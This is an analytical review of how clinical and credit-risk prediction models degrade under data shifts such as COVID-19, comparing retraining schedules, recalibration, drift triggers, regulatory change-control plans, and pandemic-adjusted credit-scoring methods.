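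The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.144 to 0.074 in the first wave. Unlike in Southampton, the outcome rate hardly changed, staying between 0.8% and 1.0%, so changes in it could not have offset a decline in this measure. Both first-wave scores are uncertain, however, because there were only 22 deaths. The confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.871 to 0.957, includes the pre-pandemic score.

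In the summer of 2020, the model trained with first-wave data scored 0.907 and the old one 0.931, so the loss from staleness was negative (−0.024). The difference was much larger for neural networks, 0.747 against 0.907. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because a model can adapt to conditions that soon disappear.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the scores suggest. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the second model's training data. That model also scored only 0.923 on its own validation patients, nearly all of whom came from before the pandemic, so it was probably weaker from the start. The researchers had drawn a new random split and tuned the model's settings again, and it ended up using 275 features instead of 587. The summer comparison may also rest on different patients. The XGBoost model with first-wave data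 caught 46% of summer deaths, with a confidence interval from 19% to 75%. Those figures correspond to 6 deaths out of 13, although 61 patients died in that period.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, tested whether the same hospital could have protected its models in advance. They trained 269 models on data up to the end of 2019. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 in early 2020 to 0.87 in the first wave. They then built further models in which they scaled down older feature values, used only the last six months of 2019, or put numerical features on a standard scale. None of these measures prevented the decline, which is not surprising, since even the records from late 2019 contain no examples of a lockdown. The large number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them were tested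 on data with the same 22 deaths.

### Switching off, waiting or retraining

A simple calculation shows when retraining on unusual data pays off. Suppose that patients with certain features have a risk r in normal times and r + d during a shock, and that a share s of the training data comes from the shock. A model that cannot tell the two periods apart predicts the average, r + s × d. Its error is (1 − s) × |d| during the shock and s × |d| afterwards. If the shock lasts for a further time T₁ after retraining, and the model then stays in use for a time T₂ after the shock has ended, the total error is

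|d| × [(1 − s) × T₁ + s × T₂]

Giving the unusual data more weight reduces this total only if T₁ is longer than T₂. Instacart could train on a few days of data because it kept replacing them with newer data, which made T₂ short, and because shoppers reported millions of outcomes a day. If a hospital retrained once a year and did so a month before a shock ended, it would use the new model for eleven months of normal conditions. It would do better to wait, unless the change turned out to be permanent.

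The formula also gives a reason to doubt that 2% of the training data did much harm in Munich. With s = 0.02, the predictions move by only a fiftieth of the difference between the two periods, which is also too little to help during the shock. Williams and colleagues raise the same concern about their retrained models in Perth, which used all past records and so gave little weight to recent changes.

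In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, Castro, McCoy and Perlis (2021) tested a model trained only on first-wave data, from COVID-19 patients admitted to six Massachusetts hospitals between March and early June 2020. They applied it to patients admitted over the following seven months. Its AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.83, but the share of patients above the high-risk cut-off who died fell from 46% to 22%. Most of this drop follows from the lower overall death rate, which was 13.3% among the original test patients and 5.8% among the later ones. The base-rate correction turns 46% into 25%. Although the model was trained on a few months of unusual data, its ranking of patients remained useful, and recalibration could have corrected most of the error in its probabilities.

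Retraining during the pandemic also worked at seven Toronto hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated a system that predicted deaths within two weeks and updated itself when it detected a shift. Hospitals learn about deaths with a delay, so the system compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones instead of waiting for outcomes. With a moving 14-day window, it detected a shift in April 2020. These updates significantly improved performance during the pandemic. Such a system can update again when conditions return to normal, which shortens T₂.

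Switching a model off makes sense when its errors are harmful and staff can manage without it, as at Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to an unexpected event, and say the choice depends on the cause of the problem. Raising the alert threshold, a milder step, would have reduced the number of alerts, but if COVID-19 patients scored as high as patients with bacterial sepsis, it would have removed true warnings along with false ones.

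Nobody could have calculated T₁ in April 2020, because nobody knew how long the changes would last. Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while and comparing them. This is safer than committing to either model, but it requires enough reliable outcomes to tell them apart. In a crisis, lenders may lack reliable outcomes if payment relief hides defaults, and hospitals may have too few outcomes. In Munich, the data from four months of surgery after the first wave included 61 deaths, and the confidence interval for the old model's AUROC still ran from 0.909 to 0.953.

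## A children's emergency department in Perth: how often to retrain

Emergency department data contain far more outcomes than the Munich surgical records, because staff admit or discharge every patient, usually within hours. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares ten retraining schedules, from weekly to never. The same team had already studied a Perth-area hospital that treats adults and children. This time they used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024, about one in five of which ended in admission.

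The model estimates each child's chance of admission from what nurses know at triage: age, sex, postcode, arrival time, urgency, main complaint and earlier visits. It can also use the nurses' free-text notes, which a language model turns into numbers. It leaves out vital signs because nurses there don't routinely take them at triage. XGBoost and up to three other models make separate predictions, and a logistic regression combines them. The researchers used the first year of records only for training and validation. They then tested the model across the next five years, always on visits later than the training data.

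### Measuring errors in beds

The hospital would use the model to plan beds, so the researchers add up the predicted probabilities of admission for all the children who arrive on a day. Three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds. If the hospital admits two of them, the error is 0.8. The daily bed error is the average size of these errors across days, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If the forecast is too low by 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 beds on three days and too high by 3.0 on the fourth, the daily bed error is (1.5 + 3.0 + 4.5 + 3.0)/4 = 3.0.

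Even a well-calibrated model makes such errors by chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the errors for different children are independent, the variance of the daily total is the number of visits times the Brier score. With 187 visits a day and the weekly model's Brier score of 0.113, the variance is 187 × 0.113 = 21, so the standard deviation is 4.6 beds. The average absolute error should then be about 0.8 × 4.6 = 3.7 beds.

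The weekly model's reported bed error is only 2.57, and in the last quarter it was 1.32. The researchers probably averaged the errors within each week before taking the absolute value, since they collected their results weekly and call the measure "absolute mean daily bed error". That would explain the low figures, because averaging over seven days would cut the chance error from 3.7 to 1.4, close to the last quarter's figure. If they did average this way, the comparison between schedules still holds, but a bed manager can expect larger errors on any single day.

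### Ten schedules compared

These are the averages over the five simulated years, with the median bed error alongside:

| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean bed error | Median bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
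| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The static model's AUROC averages only 0.021 lower than the weekly model's, so a hospital that looked only at AUROC would see little reason to retrain. But the static model's bed error is three times as large.

Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. They call the fortnightly and monthly schedules "non-inferior" to the weekly one, meaning that a statistical test found no significant difference. The test did find one for retraining every two months, but that schedule's mean error was only 0.31 beds higher than the weekly one's, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. A manager who can tolerate that increase has no reason to retrain monthly rather than every two months.

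Retraining less often did not always give worse results. Quarterly retraining had a higher mean error than half-yearly retraining but a lower median, so a few very bad weeks probably raised its mean. The dates of retraining also matter. If the three-year schedule started in July 2019, its only retraining came in July 2022, a few months after the largest shift in the data. That may be why it ranked patients as well as the weekly model on average. Repeating the simulation from several starting dates would separate the effect of the interval from the effect of the dates.

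Retraining was also unusually quick, with a full run taking about five minutes on the hospital's research computer. The study divides each month into four "weeks", so weekly retraining means 240 runs in five years, or 20 hours of computing, compared with 5 hours for monthly retraining. Checking each new model before release would probably take far longer than the extra 15 hours of computing. A lender that has to wait a year to learn whether borrowers default could not follow a monthly schedule in the same way, since its newest complete records would always be a year old. The results come from one hospital and a simulation in which nobody acted on the predictions.

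### What staleness cost, and when

The static model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, a drop of 0.053. A model retrained weekly scored 0.838 in 2024, so the lack of retraining accounted for 0.039 of the drop, or about three quarters. The remaining 0.014 arose because admissions had become harder to predict, even for an up-to-date model.

The rise in bed error came entirely from not retraining the model. The static model's error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the error of the model retrained weekly fell from 2.47 to 1.78.

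The static model's forecasts were too low, and a higher admission rate explains only a small part of this. The rate rose from 19.7% in 2019 to 20.9% in the first half of 2024, which adds about two admissions a day. The hospital admitted 38 or 39 children a day in that half-year. If the model's error of 10.6 admissions a day was all underprediction, it forecast only about 28, an average probability of 15% per child. By the standards of 2018 and 2019, the new patients looked less likely to need a bed, yet doctors admitted a larger share of them, which points to concept shift. Williams and colleagues found the largest effects in how admission related to urgency, main complaint, repeat visits and where in the department staff sent the child.

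The base-rate correction would have raised the average prediction only from 15% to 16%. A new intercept estimated from recent visits would have corrected the total. The study did not test recalibration without retraining, so it does not show how much of the benefit a hospital could get from this simpler fix.

Marked drift began in January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest COVID-19 outbreak. Visits had already fallen sharply in 2020, from 186 a day in the last quarter of 2019 to 128 in the second quarter of 2020, but the weekly model's bed error in that second quarter was 2.03, the third lowest of all 20 quarters. So the same pandemic can cause a structural break at different times for hospitals in different places.

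Even with weekly retraining, the model had some quarters with large errors. The worst was the third quarter of 2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day and the error was 5.01 beds. Across the 20 quarters, the correlation between this variability and the bed error was 0.77. A surge in arrivals should not cause much error by itself, because the forecast adds up the admission probabilities of children who have already arrived. Doctors may have admitted fewer borderline cases on crowded days, or the surges may have brought different illnesses. Retraining cannot help much with a surge that ends before its records reach the training data.

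### A classifier for old and new visits

To date the drift, Williams and colleagues used a domain classifier, a second model that tries to separate old cases from new ones. An analyst labels the visits from July 2018 to June 2019 as 0 and those from a later period as 1, leaves out whether the child was admitted, and trains a model to predict the label from the features. With equal numbers of old and new visits, the ideal output for a visit with features x is

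p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

If the features have the same distribution in both periods, a classifier that tries to tell earlier visits from later ones does no better than chance, and its AUROC is 0.5. In Perth, the features stayed relatively stable until 2021. For visits from 2022 to 2024, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, which means that, given one visit from each period, the classifier would identify the newer one 92% to 99% of the time.

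A domain classifier doesn't need outcomes, so an analyst can run it as soon as new cases arrive. But like any check on inputs alone, it can miss concept shift and react to harmless changes. If the hospital renamed the code for one very rare complaint and added a new field to every form, the new field alone would raise the AUROC to 1.

### How much history to keep

Whoever retrains the model also has to decide how far back the training data should go. As at Instacart, the choice is between more cases and more recent ones. Williams and colleagues describe a rolling window but do not give its length in the article.

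A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose n children a month arrive with a certain complaint, their chance of admission is about p, and it changes by δ each month. A model that uses the average of the past W months lags behind the current value by δW/2, and the variance of its chance error is p(1 − p)/(nW). The expected squared error is

(δW/2)² + p(1 − p)/(nW)

which is smallest when

W = [2p(1 − p)/(nδ²)]^(1/3)

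With 100 children a month, a 20% chance of admission and a drift of 0.2 percentage points a month, the best window is about nine months. With eight times as many children, it is half as long.

The model then ages until its next retraining. If developers retrain every C months, the average lag is δ(W + C)/2. With a 12-month window, this lag is 6.1δ for weekly retraining, 6.5δ for monthly and 12δ for yearly. Under gradual drift, weekly retraining gains little over monthly because most of the lag comes from the window. This would explain the nearly equal results at the top of the Perth table.

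Zhou and colleagues used real records to compare models trained on the latest four time points (years or months, depending on the dataset) with models trained on all history. To separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of its amount, they also trained models on a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the four-point window.

As the models aged, training on the full history was generally more reliable than training on the window. The window did better at every model age only in a national dataset of 941,140 patients in hospital with COVID-19, which had few features and changed quickly, as the formula would predict for a large, fast-changing population. In intensive care records from Boston, liver transplant data and a smaller COVID-19 dataset, the full history seems to have helped mainly because it contained more patients, since the smaller random sample did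 about as well as the window.

Old records helped lung cancer models in a different way. In 2003, the registries dropped their codes for the extent of the disease, and models trained on a short window lost accuracy. Models also trained on years before those codes existed could use other features instead.

These advantages appeared mostly when models stayed in use for years. For the current year's patients, the window did as well as full history or slightly better in the Boston and liver data. A hospital that retrains every month can therefore use a shorter window than one that rarely updates its model. The window and the full history differ most after a structural break. In July 2022, six months after the break in Perth, data from after the break would have made up an eighth of a history that began in July 2018, but half of a 12-month window.

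### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Developers can retrain when a measured error passes a limit instead of on fixed dates. The VA kidney study recommended responding to periods of rapid drift as well as updating regularly. In their later overview of open questions, Davis and colleagues treat fixed schedules and error limits as valid triggers for an update and do not rank them. They warn that a statistical test may detect drift too small to matter to clinicians.

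Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used a trigger to decide when to update models at a New York health system. The models predicted whether hospitalised COVID-19 patients would survive for 28 days. Survival rose from 77.0% among the patients used to develop and first test the models to 89.1% among the 25,677 later patients, so the original models' survival predictions became much too low. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated a model whenever its average calibration error exceeded 0.03, or three percentage points.

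| Update method for the main model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| New intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| All weights estimated again | 0.014 | 0.749 |

Updating only the intercept achieved more than 90% of the best improvement in calibration. For XGBoost, refitting produced the same calibration error as a new intercept, 0.015, but a lower AUROC, 0.749 against 0.759. Triggered updates therefore don't have to involve full retraining, and with only 2,000 recent patients, refitting can make ranking slightly worse. Survival changed a lot in these data, which favours updating only the intercept. The results would probably differ if the weights of individual features had changed more.

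Counting patients instead of days helps because the checks happen more often during a wave. But the researchers had to wait 28 days for each outcome, so a trigger would react at least four weeks late. They chose the limit of 0.03 and the window of 2,000 by comparing different settings, and another hospital might need different ones.

The Perth figures show how hard it can be to set a limit. The weekly average of the bed error has a standard deviation of about 4.6/√7 = 1.7 beds from chance alone. With a limit of 3 beds, a sound model would cause a false alarm in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year. With a limit of 5, false alarms would come about once in five years, but it would take eight weeks on average to detect a model that had begun to predict 3 beds too few every day. Where retraining takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes little time, so a low limit makes sense. Williams and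 colleagues suggest that future work combine a trigger based on bed error with monthly retraining as a possible minimum.

Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians sometimes notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects it, as the nurses at Michigan did with the sepsis alerts.

### When a useful model looks wrong

Scheduled and triggered retraining both rely on new outcomes to show what would have happened without the model, but the outcomes no longer show this once staff act on its predictions. In the earlier example, extra care for patients with a predicted risk above 15% halved one group's risk from 20% to 10%. If the hospital retrains every year on the previous year's records, the group's predicted risk alternates between 20% and 10%, so the group receives extra care only every other year.

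Training on all past years doesn't end the cycle. After one year without the extra care and one with it, the average risk is 15%, which is not above the limit, so the care stops. After another year without it, the average is (20 + 10 + 20)/3 = 16.7%, and the care starts again. A calibration trigger can make things worse, because the better the care works, the larger the model's apparent error and the sooner the hospital retrains it.

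Monitoring data alone may not reveal which kind of error has occurred. Vanderbilt uses a model of readmissions to judge the quality of its care. Davis and colleagues found no trend in the ratio of observed to expected readmissions for two and a half years, then signs of a decline in the last year of their data. The model might have become miscalibrated, or the hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions. Recalibrating the model would hide any improvement.

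To tell the two apart, a hospital could record which patients received extra care and estimate what their risk would have been without it. This is difficult because the patients who receive extra care already differ from the rest. According to Davis and colleagues, researchers have developed and tested methods for updating models mainly on research databases, and hospitals still need methods that account for the effects of a model's use.

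The Perth simulation avoids the problem because it uses past records. Its developers also intend the model to forecast the total number of beds, not to guide decisions about individual children. Even so, if managers opened more beds after a high forecast, doctors might admit more borderline cases, and the forecast would then seem more accurate than it was.

### Permission to update a medical model

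In the United States, a company may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a model that counts as a medical device. Seeking approval for every retraining would make a monthly schedule impractical. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the company can submit a plan for future changes along with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each.

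Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise what a plan should contain. The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For retraining, the plan includes the events that will trigger it, the parts of the model that may change, the test data and the results a new version must achieve. The plan should also cover monitoring after release and the conditions for going back to the old version.

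Updates may be automatic or manual and apply to all users or a single hospital, but they must stay within the device's intended use. For example, a company could retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but it could not use the plan to add a new kind of prediction. Departing from the plan generally requires a new application, as do most changes to the plan itself. The guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

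Regulators elsewhere are moving toward a similar approach. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends that plans include a way to block any change that fails to meet its preset criteria. It is not binding either, and not every country accepts such plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that Australia's regulator has issued its own draft guidance.

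A plan lets the manufacturer update the model, but Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models may forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain them. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate US framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that the law should neither treat these as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

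Preset criteria also have to allow for chance. The Perth department sees about 5,600 visits and 1,130 admissions a month, enough to measure an AUROC of 0.843 to within about 0.015. So a rule that rejected every new version scoring below 0.84 on the latest month would often reject a sound update. Testing the old and new versions on the same visits gives a more precise comparison, because a month of hard cases lowers both scores.

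## Credit scoring through the pandemic

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, while a hospital learns within hours whether it admitted a patient. Lenders use default models to estimate each borrower's probability of default from features such as income, existing debts and past repayments. Whether a borrower is labelled as having defaulted depends on how late a payment must be to count and how long the lender watches for it. A common definition of default is falling 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan. Under that definition, a borrower who is still paying has no label until the 12 months are over.

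### A year between the loan and its label

With this definition, a model's training data are already 12 months old when the model goes into use, as Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx*. A lender that trains a model on 1 January 2021 can use only loans issued by 1 January 2020. If the lender uses the model for a year, the newest training loans are two years old by the end of 2021, and the outcomes of the last loans approved with the model are not known until the end of 2022.

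A shorter outcome window gives newer data but measures a different outcome. One of the three datasets in *PDx*, loans for two-wheeled vehicles in India, counts borrowers who fall 30 days behind within three months, which shortens the delay to those three months. But some of these borrowers will catch up, and others who were not counted will get into trouble later.

Retraining can improve predictions despite the delay. Amed and colleagues compared unchanged models with a system that regularly trains new candidates and keeps whichever does best on recent loans. On loans from the online platform Lending Club, after 12 monthly rounds, the unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.679 and the updated one 0.701. On US small-business loans, after 12 quarterly rounds, the scores were 0.889 and 0.948. The system also did better on the Indian loans, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper lists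 scores of 0.599 and 0.725 but an improvement of only 3.1%. The Lending Club and small-business loans date from before the pandemic, when repayments in one year were a reasonable guide to the next.

Because of this delay, the pandemic also changed the labels of loans made before it began. A loan from January 2020, for example, has features from a normal economy and a label from a year of lockdowns. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) uses mortgage data with an even longer delay. Tan's models use the first 12 months of a loan's history to predict whether the borrower will fall 90 days behind in the following 24, so the label is complete only three years after the loan begins. To keep the pandemic out of the training labels, Tan had to leave out all loans from 2017 to 2019 and train on loans from 2015 and 2016.

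### What a payment holiday does to a label

In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs and then miss payments. In 2020, governments paid wage subsidies and grants, and many lenders let borrowers suspend payments (called forbearance or a payment holiday). US unemployment reached 14.8%, but many borrowers in distress never appeared in the records as defaulters.

Grants and payment holidays affect labels differently. A borrower who keeps paying because of a grant is correctly labelled as up to date, but may stop paying once the grants end. If a lender records a borrower on a payment holiday as up to date, the label hides any existing distress. If the lender instead records suspended payments as missed, some borrowers who took a holiday as a precaution will count as defaulters.

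Suppose a group of borrowers would have a default rate of r without support, and support prevents or hides a share q of those defaults. Then

recorded default rate = r × (1 − q)

If q is the same for everyone, all recorded default rates fall by the same factor. A retrained model still ranks the groups correctly, and a new intercept can correct most of the error in its probabilities once support ends. The harm is greater when support reaches some groups more than others. Suppose office workers have a default rate of 3% and receive no support, while restaurant staff would have a rate of 8% but support removes three quarters of their defaults. The recorded rates are then 3% and 2%. A model trained on them ranks restaurant staff as the safer group, and the lender finds out only after support has ended and another outcome window has passed.

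Government support was uneven in this way among Greek companies. In *Credit risk modelling within the euro area in the COVID-19 period*, Chortareas, Katsafados and colleagues (2025) built a logistic regression to predict corporate defaults, following the design of the in-house systems that euro-area central banks use to rate companies. They found that government support outweighed the effect of the pandemic, so firms' probability of default fell substantially. The smallest firms and those in services benefited most. A lender that retrained its model on these years without recording which firms had received support would therefore have underestimated the later risk of the smallest firms and those in services.

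Recorded defaults did not fall everywhere. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) cites research on marketplace lending, in which online platforms match borrowers with investors. The probability of default on these loans rose from 5.6% before the pandemic to 7.9% during it.

According to Breeden, many lenders left 2020 and 2021 out of their training data, while others included them unadjusted or gave them less weight. Some stopped using their own models and went back to simple cut-offs on a credit bureau's score. Leaving the years out avoids the error hospitals risk when they retrain on data from a temporary shock, but it makes the newest training data even older.

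### Separating the loan from the month

Breeden proposes keeping the pandemic records and removing the effect of the period. The method starts with an age-period-cohort model, a tool from epidemiology. For a loan of age a, from the origination group (or vintage) v, in calendar month t,

log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F is the lifecycle, the typical rise and fall in risk as a loan gets older. G measures whether loans made on a given date are better or worse than others. H, the environment, covers anything that raises or lowers every borrower's risk in a given month, including recessions, grants and payment holidays. A default here is the first time a loan is 60 days or more behind on payments.

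The three terms have no unique solution, because a loan's age is the current date minus its origination date, so t = v + a. For any number c,

[F(a) + c × a] + [G(v) + c × v] + [H(t) − c × t] = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

The data fit two explanations equally well: the economy is steadily improving while each new vintage is worse than the last, or neither is happening. More data cannot settle which is right. The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends, so a sudden jump in H in spring 2020 is real under either explanation. Breeden assumes that H has no long-term trend, which is plausible for records that start in 1999 and cover several recessions. A lender with only five years of data would have much less reason to assume this.

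The second step is the credit score itself. Breeden gives each loan one row per month, with the label 0 until the month of default, and fits

log-odds of default = F(a) + H(t) + c₁s₁ + … + cₖsₖ

The s terms are facts known when the loan began, such as the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the home's value, and the interest rate. F and H come from the first step and are offsets, meaning their coefficients stay fixed at 1. The regression estimates only the c terms, which describe how a loan differs from the average loan of its age in that month.

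Suppose F + H is −7 in a normal month and −5 in a bad one. The average loan then has a default risk of 0.09% in the normal month and 0.67% in the bad one. For a loan whose features add 1 to the log-odds, the risks are 0.25% and 1.8%. The features have the same weight in both months, and the offset accounts for the difference between the months. Without the offset, if the data had many risky borrowers in bad months, the estimated feature weights could include some of the months' effect.

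Boosted trees can use the same offsets. Breeden starts them from F(a) + H(t) instead of a constant prediction, so the trees learn only the variation that loan age and calendar month don't explain.

### Where the gain of 0.28 comes from

Breeden estimated F and H on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders. The scores use loans from 2016 onwards. Breeden fitted each model to two years of data and tested it on the other years and on loans from Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart. The results are Gini coefficients, which many lenders prefer to the AUROC. The Gini is 2 × AUROC − 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

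The table shows results for logistic regression on Fannie Mae loans, taken from a March 2025 draft by Breeden. The draft's main findings match those of the published paper. Each cell gives the Gini without the offsets, then with them.

| Training data | Tested on 2016–17 | Tested on 2018–19 | Tested on 2020–21 | Tested on 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
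| 2018–19 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| 2020–21 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| 2022–23 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

The offsets raised the Gini for 2020–21 by about 0.28 and made little difference in most other periods. Boosted trees gave nearly the same results. The scores were lower on Freddie Mac loans, but the pattern was similar. Breeden attributes the gain to better training, because removing the effects of the environment lets the model learn which borrowers are riskier in any conditions.

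The table does not support this explanation. The gain is just as large for the model trained on 2016–17 data, which contain no pandemic effects to correct. The gain more likely comes from the test, which covers 24 months. If the Gini pools them all, adding the environment term H(t) ranks loans in bad months above loans in good ones. Breeden argues that the term cannot affect ranking because it shifts all loans equally in a given month, but that reasoning applies only to rankings within a single month.

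Pooling loans from different months can add to a score's Gini. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loans default in one month and 10 of 1,000 in another, and a score gives all loans within a month the same value, but a higher one in the first month. The score cannot distinguish between borrowers in the same month, so it doesn't help a lender choose among today's applicants. Yet its pooled Gini is 0.34, the difference between the first month's share of the defaults (83%) and its share of the other loans (49%).

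The tests also used the actual environment in each month, which Breeden calls an "ideal scenario validation". Nobody could have known the environment for April 2020 in advance, so the results do not show how well a lender could have predicted defaults at the time.

Applying the model trained on 2020–21 to other years is a better test of whether the offsets repair pandemic data. Adding offsets raised its Gini from 0.58 to 0.59 for 2016–17, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.53 for 2018–19 and from 0.51 to 0.50 for 2022–23, so there is no sign that they helped. Among the models trained on earlier data, the 2018–19 model without offsets did best for 2022–23, with a Gini of 0.55. Lenders that left the pandemic years out were probably right, at least for these mortgages, although including them lowered Gini by only 0.04, or AUROC by 0.02.

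Breeden also concludes that lenders need not rebuild their scores often. The figures are consistent with that, but the offsets are not the reason, because the ranking of mortgage borrowers lost little accuracy over six years with or without them. Without offsets, the 2016–17 model scored 0.54 on 2022–23 loans, and a model fitted to 2022–23 loans scored 0.56.

Predicted probabilities may have decayed more. The vintage term G was high for loans from 2006 to 2008 and from 2022 to 2024, so those borrowers were riskier than predicted from their recorded features. Breeden attributes this to sudden changes in interest rates, which change who applies for a loan. The tested scores leave G out, and Breeden advises lenders to track the error for each vintage and add it to their forecasts.

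Breeden works for the company Deep Future Analytics and declares no conflict of interest. According to the paper, the method helps more with car loans, credit cards and personal loans, but the evidence comes from internal analyses that outsiders cannot check.

### Adding unemployment and house prices

Modelers can also describe the period by adding macroeconomic variables, such as the unemployment rate, to each borrower's row. Suppose a model learned from earlier recessions that each extra point of unemployment adds 0.15 to the log-odds of default. A rise of 11 points then multiplies the odds by e^1.65 = 5.2 and raises a 2% risk to 9.6%. In 2020, support kept most borrowers from following that pattern. Retraining on the new data could make the model worse, because it would learn that high unemployment is fairly harmless.

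Macroeconomic variables can also fail in an ordinary crisis. Tan trained models on Fannie Mae loans from 2004 and 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009. The default rate rose from 1.3% for 2004 loans to 9.8% for 2007 loans. Adding eight columns for unemployment and house-price growth lowered the AUROC by 0.002. Unemployment ranged from 4.4% to 5.6% in the training data but later reached 10%. Decision trees cannot extrapolate, so the models could not use the new columns to account for how bad conditions had become. Under a random split, the same columns raised the AUROC by 0.017, because unemployment then roughly indicated a loan's date and the model could learn which vintages had high default rates.

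Tan's alternative uses the same two series to change how the model reads a borrower's payment history. The basic version keeps a running total of past trouble,

eₜ = α × eₜ₋₁ + g(xₜ)

where xₜ is, for example, how far behind the borrower is in month t, g rises with x, and α sets how quickly old trouble fades. With α = 0.8, a missed payment still has 51% of its weight after three months, and with α = 0.5 it has 12.5%. In the new version, unemployment and house prices can change the speed of fading, the weight of new trouble or the level at which trouble starts to count. A worse payment record can never lower the predicted risk, a property that bank reviewers often want.

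This raised the AUROC on crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021 at Fannie Mae and by 0.006 to 0.013 at Freddie Mac. When Tan replaced the two series with calendar time, the AUROC fell by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, so their economic content mattered. But the method was unstable. With a single boosted-tree model on top, the change in AUROC for Fannie Mae ranged from −0.011 to +0.018 depending on the random seed. The gains above come from averaging five such models.

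A follow-up with state-level data indicated that the gain came from comparing loans of different vintages, with no clear improvement in ranking loans within a vintage. Breeden's results have the same limitation. Such a gain helps a bank see which parts of its existing portfolio are at risk, but does not help it choose among this month's applicants.

For loans from 2020 and 2021, the gain was only 0.004 to 0.005 at Fannie Mae and too small to distinguish from zero at Freddie Mac. This time the Fannie Mae gain did appear within vintages. But Tan's outcome window opens a year after a loan begins, so these outcomes date from 2021 onwards, when unemployment had already fallen a long way. They therefore provide little evidence of how the method would have worked in spring 2020. Tan did not test the plain macroeconomic columns on these loans.

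Banks still need macroeconomic variables for one purpose, estimating losses in a recession that has not happened. Breeden's H(t) measures the past without explaining it, so a bank cannot calculate it for a hypothetical rise in unemployment. *Forecasting Corporate Default Probabilities* (Cascarino, Ciocchetta and colleagues, 2025), from the Bank of Italy, combines company accounts with macroeconomic series for this reason. A forecaster has a scenario for the economy but not for each company's accounts.

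### The population stability index

While lenders wait for outcomes, they can at least check whether new borrowers resemble the old ones. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts borrowers into bands, often by their score, and compares the share in each band now, q_j, with its share when the model was built, p_j:

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

If the share of borrowers in the low-risk band rises from 20% to 30%, the high-risk share falls from 30% to 20%, and the middle share stays at 50%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.081. This is the sum of 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.0405 from the low-risk band, −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.0405 from the high-risk band, and zero from the middle band.

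*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index and its thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. A value below 0.10 calls for no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the lender should rebuild the model. Lewis gave these figures in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that lenders use them without knowing how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

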